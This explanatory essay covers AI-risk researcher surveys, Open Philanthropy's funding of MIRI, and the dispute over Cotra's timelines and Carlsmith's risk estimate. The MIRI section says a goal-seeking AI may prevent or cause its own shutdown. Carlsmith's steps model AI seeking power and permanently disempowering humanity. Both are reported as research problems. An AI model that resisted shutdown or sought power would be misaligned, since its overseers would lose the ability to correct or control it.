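In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted, and the median was 30%. Both questions covered outcomes other than extinction, and one respondent was unsure whether to count a wonderful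 future that could have been far better still.

Bensinger published the individual answers without names. The table gives medians calculated from them, with the lowest and highest answers in brackets. It leaves out one person who gave ranges instead of single figures.

| Affiliation given | Replies | Too little safety research | AI not doing what deployers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% (26–98%) | 70% (66–98%) |
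| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% (2–25%) | 26% (2–30%) |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 10% (8–50%) | 15% (10–56%) |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% (5–25%) | 42.5% (6–50%) |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% (10–68%) | 39% (15–63%) |
| None | 16 | 20% (3–92%) | 35% (3–95%) |

In Bensinger's survey, every respondent from MIRI gave a higher probability that AI would fail to do what its deployers wanted than anyone who named another organisation. But these groups were tiny, and most of the people Bensinger contacted did not reply. Five of the respondents who named no employer also gave high estimates, of 70% or more. Bensinger had overestimated how much others agreed with him. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a similar risk above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 survey respondents he considered comparable did.

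Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had surveyed a similar group in August 2020 and got lower figures than Bensinger. They contacted 135 researchers, and 75 replied. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. They counted war and deliberate misuse as well as misaligned AI, so their figures should have been higher than Bensinger's, all else being equal.

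MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation, but only 1 of 43 in the other survey. This does not explain the difference between the medians. Without the five, Bensinger's medians would be 15% and 30%. Also excluding everyone who named no employer, in case some worked at MIRI, would make them 12.5% and 26%.

The difference may have more to do with who else took part and how they answered. Clarke and his colleagues did not contact OpenAI or DeepMind, and they included more small groups and organisations whose main concern was not advanced AI. They also gave respondents a list of answers to choose from, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger let people write any number, but some respondents knew that he thought the risk was high. "Existential catastrophe" may also sound more extreme than a future "drastically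 less" valuable than it could have been. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributed.

In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the scenario closest to Yudkowsky's, in which a single hostile AI rapidly takes over the world. They may have come to find it less plausible, or to expect some other catastrophe first. Bensinger said his survey was a one-off. Both surveys took place before ChatGPT, so they help show how the camps differed at the time but are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

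### How MIRI gave up most of its research

MIRI did try working on machine learning. In 2016 it announced that it would spend about half its time on a new programme about aligning advanced learning systems and the other half on its earlier agenda. According to *Agent foundations*, a page on the personal wiki Issawiki, MIRI cancelled the new programme when two researchers left.

Researchers on the older agenda struggled to design an agent that would let people switch it off. A robot that earns 10 points for fetching coffee and none for being shut down has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If its designers offer 15 points for being shut down, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If they make the two outcomes equal, it has no reason to interfere, but also no reason to repair a broken switch. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had "tried and failed" to find a coherent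 formula for an agent that would accept being shut down without seeking it. He took this as a sign that accepting correction goes against the nature of any system that is good at pursuing goals.

Christiano thought the failure was weak evidence. Very few people had worked on alignment, and he doubted that MIRI could have solved most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. MIRI's experience shows that one group of capable people could not find a formula, but not whether a larger field would have found one or whether safe AI needs one.

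By September 2021, according to MIRI's summary of the conversations, Yudkowsky thought the situation looked "incredibly grim". He believed the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising ideas for changing that. He could not say which unexpected development might help, so he suggested preparing for several by finding exceptional new researchers and building the capacity to run large machine-learning experiments in secret.

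Shorter timelines also became a problem for MIRI. Soares and Fallenstein had written in 2014 for readers who thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away, and the kind of theory they wanted can take that long to develop. By autumn 2023, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was nine years. MIRI's turn to policy and public communication soon afterwards follows from its other beliefs. If researchers need decades, have only years and cannot learn from a fatal mistake, the most useful thing left to do is gain more time. Christiano expected to learn from each generation of AI and use it to help with the next, so short timelines gave him a reason to work faster on the same research.

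## Why did Open Philanthropy fund MIRI despite its doubts?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, although its staff doubted that MIRI's mathematics would do much to make AI safe. The grant was the largest MIRI had received, and Open Philanthropy awarded about $14.3 million more by the end of 2020. Before the first grant, Open Philanthropy asked a dozen researchers to assess MIRI's work, and it published many of their reviews with MIRI's comments. Few other disagreements between MIRI and supporters of machine-learning alignment are as well documented.

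### How the review worked

In 2012 Karnofsky complained that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. By 2016 he was Open Philanthropy's executive director and could ask experts to look at the institute's work. Nick Beckstead led the investigation. Daniel Dewey, who was responsible for grants on AI risk, did much of the technical assessment.

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly good. Open Philanthropy explained in its account of the grant that it had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what MIRI's next hire might contribute. Open Philanthropy also hoped to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped to write. Four of the submissions were about how confident to be in unproved mathematical statements, and the fifth was about software that reasons about software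 like itself.

Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and outside reviewers different questions about MIRI's work. The four advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, were machine-learning researchers interested in safety. The eight outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Beckstead described the plan in an email that Soares (2016) reprints in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. The outside reviewers would judge how reasonable, original and difficult the work was, and how much it added to the theory of reasoning. Only the advisers would judge whether it helped reduce the risk from AI.

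Two advisers and one or two outsiders read each of the four written papers. The remaining result was logical induction, MIRI's method of pricing unproved statements like shares. MIRI had not finished writing it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme as a whole. He, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a day to discuss their impressions.

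### What the reviewers thought

The paper on self-reasoning software impressed the reviewers most. Suppose a program may replace itself with a new version only after proving that version safe, and the new version must check its own successor in the same way. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot prove that proofs resting on its own assumptions can be trusted. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got round this by giving each version stronger assumptions than its successor. A program that assumes enough for ten rounds of checking can approve a successor that assumes enough for nine, and so on.

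In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. One adviser thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. They expected future AI to rely mainly on rules of thumb and to use formal proof only where it was convenient.

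Reviewers thought less of "Inductive Coherence", a paper on making probabilities respect the logical links between statements. One outside reviewer objected that its algorithm would be extremely slow, and that anyone who stopped it early probably couldn't tell how close its answer was to the final one. An adviser added that a system could meet the paper's standard and still treat a statement it had not proved as certain, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" is about learning when feedback may arrive very late. One outside reviewer found gaps in its main proof, and another thought the paper added very little to existing knowledge.

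Open Philanthropy judged that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced all the submissions in one to three years. Its advisers thought a student with a supervisor would have done substantially more. Open Philanthropy also concluded, more tentatively, that MIRI's programme had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund.

The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Deep learning has driven most of the progress in AI since 2016, so this scenario looks more likely now than it did then. If it happens, the advisers will have been right to worry that MIRI's theory would not apply, but this would not show that their own methods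 are good enough.

### What MIRI predicted, and how it replied

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict how people would react. The table compares Soares's predictions for the outside reviewers with what happened.

| Paper | Chance of a good / middling / bad reception | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reasoning software | 10% / 65% / 25% | Its one outside reviewer praised it highly |
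| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither outsider was very impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% / 57% / 35% | One outsider found gaps in the proof, the other saw little new |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% / 35% / 40% | Reviewers disagreed widely |

Soares correctly predicted that the reviewers would mostly be unimpressed, but he had given the paper they liked best only a 10% chance of a good reception. He had warned Beckstead that he had not thought very hard about the numbers. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. When a reviewer questioned the proof, MIRI published clarifications and Soares conceded that it had been "a bit lax".

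MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is true, their low opinion is weak evidence against MIRI. But any research group could make this defense, so a funder needs another way to tell whether the work is good. Soares did say he would be very surprised if an adviser understood exactly why MIRI cared about uncertainty in mathematics, understood "Inductive Coherence", and still found the paper irrelevant. In the published review that comes closest to this, an adviser doubts that the paper is relevant but thinks it "very possible" that they have misjudged it.

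Yudkowsky thought the reviewers would look for the wrong qualities. In an email that Soares excerpts, he argued that techniques people could use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He regarded hard proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. Open Philanthropy, however, had asked the outside reviewers how long a graduate student would need to produce similar results. If he was right, reviewers answering that question would undervalue the best ideas. His view may be right, but a funder who accepts it still can't tell a simple idea that matters from one that doesn't, at least until somebody builds something with it.

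MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. Soares agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was compelling on its own. He found it interesting that the obvious method for respecting logic and the obvious method for learning from patterns did not fit together. MIRI's attempts to reconcile them had led to logical induction, which no outside reviewer had seen.

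An adviser gave a recent improvement to Q-learning as an example of the research they would like to see. Q-learning, a popular way of training AI by trial and error, tends to overestimate how good the AI's situation is, and the new version corrected this. Soares agreed that such work was useful, but he thought machine-learning researchers would do it anyway, so MIRI could contribute more by choosing problems they would neglect. Reviews of a few papers could not settle what he suspected was the real disagreement, which was about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe without a theory of how it reasons, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI people build first.

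### Why give anything, and why not more?

MIRI could survive without the grant. It spent about $2 million a year, had at least $2.4 million in reserve, and expected other donors to cover most or all of its costs for 2016. Open Philanthropy was therefore mainly deciding how much to help MIRI grow. It considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against this mainly because it doubted the value of the research they would do.

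Open Philanthropy gave MIRI some money because it also doubted its own assessment. MIRI had worked on the problem for years while few others did, and it was hard to find anyone clearly qualified to evaluate the results. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. If he saw something they had missed, refusing the grant could have been a serious mistake, especially because MIRI's research was less likely than most to attract conventional funding.

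A made-up example shows why a sceptic might reasonably pay for research. Suppose a $500,000 grant has a 10% chance of producing research worth $20 million and is otherwise wasted. On average it is worth $2 million, four times its cost, even though it will probably fail. Tripling the grant would make sense only if the extra researchers raised the chance of success or the value of the result by enough. In 2017 Dewey did estimate a chance of about 10% that MIRI's theory, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He wanted somebody to keep working on it but was ambivalent about paying MIRI to expand. The $20 million is harder to defend than the 10%, because nobody knows how to put a dollar value on a theory that might prevent a catastrophe.

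Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's unusual pessimism, which might help MIRI's staff notice flaws in standard approaches that more optimistic researchers would miss. MIRI might also attract people to the field without taking them away from the leading AI laboratories, where Open Philanthropy guessed safety researchers could do more good. And some of MIRI's staff had just begun a machine learning programme, which Open Philanthropy thought it might come to rate more highly.

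Other reasons had little to do with the quality of MIRI's current research. MIRI had been writing in detail about the value alignment problem since at least 2001, and the advisers and grant staff broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some money for this. It had also helped to start other projects, including the Center for Applied Rationality, and its senior staff had spent a great deal of time on the review. Open Philanthropy considered MIRI "particularly well-aligned with our values".

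Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with bringing the alignment problem to people's attention. But it also thought MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and that this had made mainstream AI researchers, including some of those best able to work on the problem, more dismissive of it. Some had avoided safety research for fear of being linked with MIRI. Open Philanthropy also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by staff, little contact with universities, and a research team in which only one recent recruit had much practical experience of machine learning.

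Open Philanthropy wrote that it could have made a case for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 partly because of the message this would send. The sum was similar to what it expected to offer good, but not the very best, academics in the field. It stressed that this did not mean MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs. It was likely to renew the grant after one year and planned a deeper reassessment after two years, when MIRI would probably need a stronger case for its theory, impressive results in machine learning or some other new achievement.

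### How the grants grew

In October 2017, without waiting two years, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It explained that a machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field had reviewed logical induction very favourably. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers also rated the researcher as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone so qualified who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now had more reason to believe that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

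One expert's enthusiasm can be a good reason to fund an unusual project. Averaging reviewers' opinions favours work that everyone finds acceptable, and a funder looking for rare successes may learn more from one excited expert than from five who are mildly positive. But one expert's enthusiasm is weaker evidence when the funder has asked many experts. If each of ten reviewers has a 10% chance of loving a paper that will never be useful, the chance that at least one will love it is about 65%.

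Open Philanthropy based the size of its 2017 grant on its usual practice of paying no more than half of an organisation's costs, so that the organisation would not depend too heavily on a single funder. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020, and that MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere.

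Open Philanthropy changed how it decided the next grants. A new committee of staff and trusted outside advisers read and discussed material from several organisations linked to effective altruism. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals, a method it chose to leave room for individual judgement. For example, if four members wanted to give an organisation $1 million and a fifth wanted to give it $6 million, the average would be $2 million, whereas a majority vote would produce $1 million.

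| Award | Amount | Share of MIRI's budget | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | About 25% | Staff judgement after the review |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | 50% of a conservative estimate for 2018–2020 | Half of estimated spending |
| 2018 | $150,000 for retraining | Not known | Separate project grant |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Not known | Committee average |
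| February 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | About 53%, or 60% with money left from 2019 | Committee average |

The award for 2019 was originally $2,112,500. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records that the funder added the rest that November. Because this grant overlapped with the one from 2017, MIRI (2019) expected its yearly support from Open Philanthropy to rise from $1.4 million to about $2.31 million. The $150,000 was for programmers and other technical people who wanted to leave their jobs and retrain for AI safety. In November 2020 Open Philanthropy also sent $50,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, a forecasting project. The table leaves this out because MIRI was only passing the money on.

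Open Philanthropy confirms the 2020 figure of $7,703,750. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* puts Good Ventures' share at $6,243,750. Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to supply the remaining $1.46 million, but Open Philanthropy dropped its partnership with him and other funders paid instead. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the second half of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy had preferred to provide no more than half, and the larger share left MIRI more exposed if its largest funder changed its mind.

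As the grants grew, Open Philanthropy published less about its reasons. It had explained the $500,000 grant over many pages, but it said little more about the grant 15 times as large than that the advantages and drawbacks were much the same as before and that the committee had set the amount. From late 2018 MIRI also kept most of its new research private by default, so outsiders could judge less of its work. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had become more confident in MIRI's theory, wanted to support its plans to grow, or simply had more money to divide.

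### Who was qualified to judge?

The four technical advisers favored a different approach to safety research from MIRI's, and they were assessing MIRI for a funder that might have to choose between the two. When MIRI announced the 2016 grant, it noted that all four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed safety research on machine-learning systems, and that Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund such work. Amodei worked at OpenAI, which received $30 million from Open Philanthropy the following year.

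The advisers may still have judged fairly. Christiano was among the strongest advocates of the machine-learning approach, yet he was the adviser most favourable to MIRI. The outside academics had no obvious stake in the dispute, and most of them were also unimpressed by the papers, which makes it harder to blame the advisers' low opinion on rivalry.

But the outsiders assessed only the mathematics. Open Philanthropy had not asked them whether it would help to prevent a catastrophe, and relied on its advisers and staff for that judgement. The more damaging conclusion, that MIRI's programme had little potential to reduce AI risk, therefore had no independent check. Open Philanthropy seems to have recognised that this conclusion was less well supported, since it described it as "particularly tentative".

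Better judges would have been hard to find. Most computer scientists had never thought seriously about AI risk. Those who had, and who shared MIRI's assumptions, were often its colleagues or friends and would have had the opposite bias. Open Philanthropy could have asked some of them anyway and published their opinions beside those of its advisers, so that readers could see how much of the verdict depended on what each reviewer already believed about future AI. For the same reason, someone who knew MIRI's assumptions well but rejected its conclusions was an especially useful judge, and Christiano came closest to fitting that description.

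A sympathetic account would call the funding careful pluralism. Open Philanthropy paid for research it doubted because its doubts might be wrong, gave less than MIRI could have used, and published the objections for other donors to read. It also let MIRI respond to the reviewers on Open Philanthropy's website. A funder that only wanted to promote its advisers' methods could have cited the expert reviews to justify giving MIRI nothing.

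A less sympathetic account is that Open Philanthropy's own network set the standard. Open Philanthropy chose the advisers, and one of them vouched for the reviewer whose enthusiasm helped MIRI in 2017. Open Philanthropy described the later committee as "a small set of close-in people". It also counted shared values and past service to the movement in MIRI's favour. An unknown group of mathematicians with the same reviews would probably have received much less, if anything, because several of the stated reasons for the grant would not have applied to them.

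The 2016 grant fits the sympathetic account better. The network clearly mattered, but Open Philanthropy disclosed how, and the people in it disagreed with MIRI and with one another. There is much less evidence about 2019 and 2020, when the sums were larger and Open Philanthropy relied on a private average instead of a published argument. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* acknowledges that Open Philanthropy was not providing as much oversight and vetting as it would have liked, and that individual donors sometimes thought it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. A donor would have been making that mistake if they took the $7.7 million as a sign that experts had been persuaded of the value of MIRI's research.

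## Did the funder's forecasts decide who got money?

Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for limiting its early support for MIRI were mostly about MIRI's research. Yudkowsky suspects that the funder's forecasts mattered more. He made this charge on the EA Forum and LessWrong on 20 December 2025, and asked people who had been inside Open Philanthropy to show him where he was wrong.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, particularly those in Oxford, had predicted too late a date for powerful AI and too low a chance of ruin. He believed that these opinions controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". He cited two reports by its staff. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median arrival date about 30 years away, and Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report put the risk of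 catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him in person that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on views like these.

He would change his mind if someone showed that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had real power over substantial sums, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Proof that Open Philanthropy let staff disagree would not persuade him, nor would public statements that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared such statements to those of a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who tells people heading for the lifeboats that there is a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week.

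Yudkowsky excluded later opinions because he thinks Open Philanthropy settled on whatever views drew the least contempt from people it cared about. After ChatGPT came out, short timelines no longer drew that contempt.

### Cotra's forecast

Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which Open Philanthropy defined as AI with an impact as great as the industrial revolution's. She took this to mean AI that would speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she treated computing power as a key bottleneck, so she could ask how many calculations it would take to train such a system and when somebody would be able to afford them.

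Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. Three assume a neural network comparable to the human brain and differ in how far ahead the network must learn to plan. The table gives her median for each anchor, assuming 2020 methods. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced AI of that year, took about 10²³ calculations to train.

| Anchor | Calculations needed |
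|---|---|
| What one human brain does while growing up, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ |
| Brain-like network, short tasks | 10³¹ |
| Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Brain-like network, medium-length tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Brain-like network, long tasks | 10³⁸ |
| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ |

She weighted these guesses by plausibility and projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, spending would rise and better algorithms would reduce the calculations needed. According to the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra*, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

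Yudkowsky thought the method could not work, because the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to how much a differently built machine needs. He summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He added that if she insisted on knowing the direction of the error, her timelines were too long.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) partly defends the method, arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so that using only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, would give nearly the same date. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) replies in support of Yudkowsky, noting that nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor. What individual worms compute has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved, so the essay argues that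 readers should distrust the other anchors too. Even if the extremes cancel out and the worms had little effect on the result, the remaining anchor could still be unsound.

Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked readers not to share key graphs widely, because her conclusions "don't reflect Open Phil's 'institutional view' yet". But Karnofsky, by then co-chief executive, gave her work a good deal of publicity. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called it the forecast he found most informative. In another post there, he gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, which was slightly later than her forecast. Yudkowsky was therefore right that a leader of Open Philanthropy relied on the report and expected longer timelines than Cotra did. Karnofsky (2021), in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, stressed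 that he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard and used the method to set rough limits.

### How Carlsmith reached 5%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the six probabilities.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
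|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that makes plans, understands how power would help it, and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
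| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Yudkowsky calls this a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy". People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower final probability. Someone who gives every step 90% ends up at 53% after six steps and 35% after ten. People also find it hard to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier steps had happened. And a catastrophe might happen without one of the steps.

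Small changes to the inputs can greatly change the result. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five estimates, and leaving the sixth alone, gives 75% × 90% × 50% × 75% × 50% × 95%, or about 12%. This more than doubles the estimated risk, though none of the new figures would look strange to someone who accepted the old ones. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

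Carlsmith answered the objection in the report, saying that some events do require many things to happen and that a forecast with fewer steps can hide this. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one is right given the steps before it. The fifth step, for example, has to be judged in a world where AI systems have already sought power and done damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and where earlier warnings did not lead people to prevent it. A forecaster who judges that step from today's world will probably choose too low a number. The error is then in that probability and not in the multiplication, so a critic should be able to say which probability is wrong and why.

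As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted this was weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. He also said that his figure left out some routes to catastrophe, and that he would probably add a percentage point or two for them.

Carlsmith's 5% also includes a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070. If someone can, his figures imply a risk of about 8%. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Cotra moved her median to 2040 the same year. Both revisions moved closer to Yudkowsky's position, so he can fairly cite them as signs that the original estimates were too optimistic. They also make it harder to argue that Open Philanthropy's researchers changed their views only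 after ChatGPT had made it respectable to do so.

### What did people in Oxford believe?

Toby Ord answered the charge about Oxford with records from 2017, when he asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, not including Bostrom, to draw curves showing how likely they thought artificial general intelligence was by each date. They drew them without seeing one another's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, which was only 17 years away at the time, and removing any one person doesn't change it. Ord's own median was 2034.

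William MacAskill also recalled that Ord had expected AI in about 15 years. MacAskill remembered a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AI might be five years away. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected it in 10 to 20 years. He thought his own timelines had been wrong, but said that people should not treat his views as representative of Oxford's.

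Ord's figures are better evidence than memories, and they contradict the claim that Oxford as a whole had long timelines. They contradict the claim about risk less clearly, because Ord put existential risk from AI at 10% in *The Precipice*, exactly Yudkowsky's threshold. The exercise covered only eight people, and they did not control Open Philanthropy's budget.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied on the EA Forum that Yudkowsky was right about the direction in which others' beliefs had differed from his own but overstated the size of the difference. He disagreed more about the purpose of the two reports. He had seen them as "earnest attempts" by staff to work out what was true and to publish their reasoning so that others could argue with it. He thought it was awkward that the writers worked for a large funder, but that this mattered less than having the discussion at all. Yudkowsky accepted that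 the writers were earnest but thought they had still ended up with absurd and self-serving beliefs, because they underestimated how hard it is to stop funders and friends from influencing a forecast.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Matthew Barnett pointed out that Yudkowsky's post treats Cotra's date as a forecast of artificial general intelligence, though her definition was much stricter and required the world economy to grow by 20% a year. An AI could match people at most work long before that happened, because factories take time to build and governments may restrict what companies do with the technology. Barnett considers 2050 a reasonable median for what Cotra defined, and his own is around 2045.

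By that definition, transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say Cotra's forecast was wrong. But Barnett's defence works less well against Yudkowsky, who expects the catastrophe to come before any burst of growth. If he is right, the forecast date for rapid growth may be too late to serve as a warning.

Progress since 2020 has also been much faster than Cotra assumed. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten described AI systems that could do tasks that take people hours and were close to doing a full day's work. By December, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most current forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

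Much of Cotra's error came from assuming that better algorithms would make training only about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure has been about three. She had relied mainly on a paper about image recognition, and wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. She came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her low estimate for algorithms, along with some smaller errors, led her to expect effective computing power to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

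In a simplified calculation, the difference in growth rates moves the date by about ten years. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ calculations to the medium-task anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ requires a 300-billion-fold increase. At 3.6-fold a year this takes about 21 years, until 2041. At 10.7-fold it takes about 11, until 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 partly because she gave weight to larger requirements and expected spending to grow more slowly over time. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published an updated model in 2023 that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, and got 2043. In 2025, John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model and got 2030.

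Cotra's median now looks about 20 years too late as a forecast of general AI. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* concludes that her forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's much better, but his was harder to score. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. One commenter took the bet and the remark to imply a median of 2028 to 2030, though Yudkowsky had said the bet was not very serious. The commenter argued that Cotra will have been closer if AI able to kill everyone and run the economy arrives after about 2037.

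Cotra's forecast looks better beside those of people outside the field. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's post noted that Cotra's 2020 report predicted $1 billion training runs by 2025. Two years later, a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030. Ord's colleagues did better than Cotra on the date, but Open Philanthropy was already betting on faster progress than most forecasters thought likely.

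Carlsmith's estimate is harder to judge because it concerns AI that nobody has built yet. Humanity's survival to 2026 is therefore only weak evidence about it. Even if his 5% was too low, events so far can't show by how much.

### Did the forecasts steer grants?

A respondent posting as Buck argued that Open Philanthropy had made largely the same grants it would have made with better forecasts. He believed that most of its AI safety money funded work aimed at cases with shorter timelines and higher risk than the two reports suggested, because staff thought they could help most in those cases. In his view, a funder that planned only for AI in more than 30 years and a risk below 10% would have spent the money very differently.

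Suppose a funder gives AI a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years. One project is useful only if it does, and another only if it doesn't. Few people are preparing for early AI, so a dollar does 10 units of good if the first project turns out to be useful, and 1 unit if the second does. On average, the first project is worth 2 units per dollar (20% × 10) and the second 0.8 (80% × 1). The funder should choose the first project whenever the chance of early AI is above about 9%, even if it thinks AI will probably come much later. But if the chance were 60%, the first project would be worth 6 units per dollar. A better forecast might therefore lead the funder to spend far more, and sooner, without changing which project it chooses.

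Karnofsky had said something similar publicly before any of the disputed reports. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area without this belief, but that the belief was important to giving it such high priority. The possibility of transformative AI within 20 years therefore affected the budget, even though Open Philanthropy's leaders thought at the time that it would more likely take longer.

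Karnofsky also replied to Yudkowsky. He said that when he oversaw the work on AI risk, from 2016 to 2022, he spent considerable time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He compared himself to a trader, who can decide whether to buy a share without forecasting its exact price. He now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031, and accepts that his old timelines may count as bad. But he thinks that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse grants. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, and some wanted Open Philanthropy to give money away as fast as it could.

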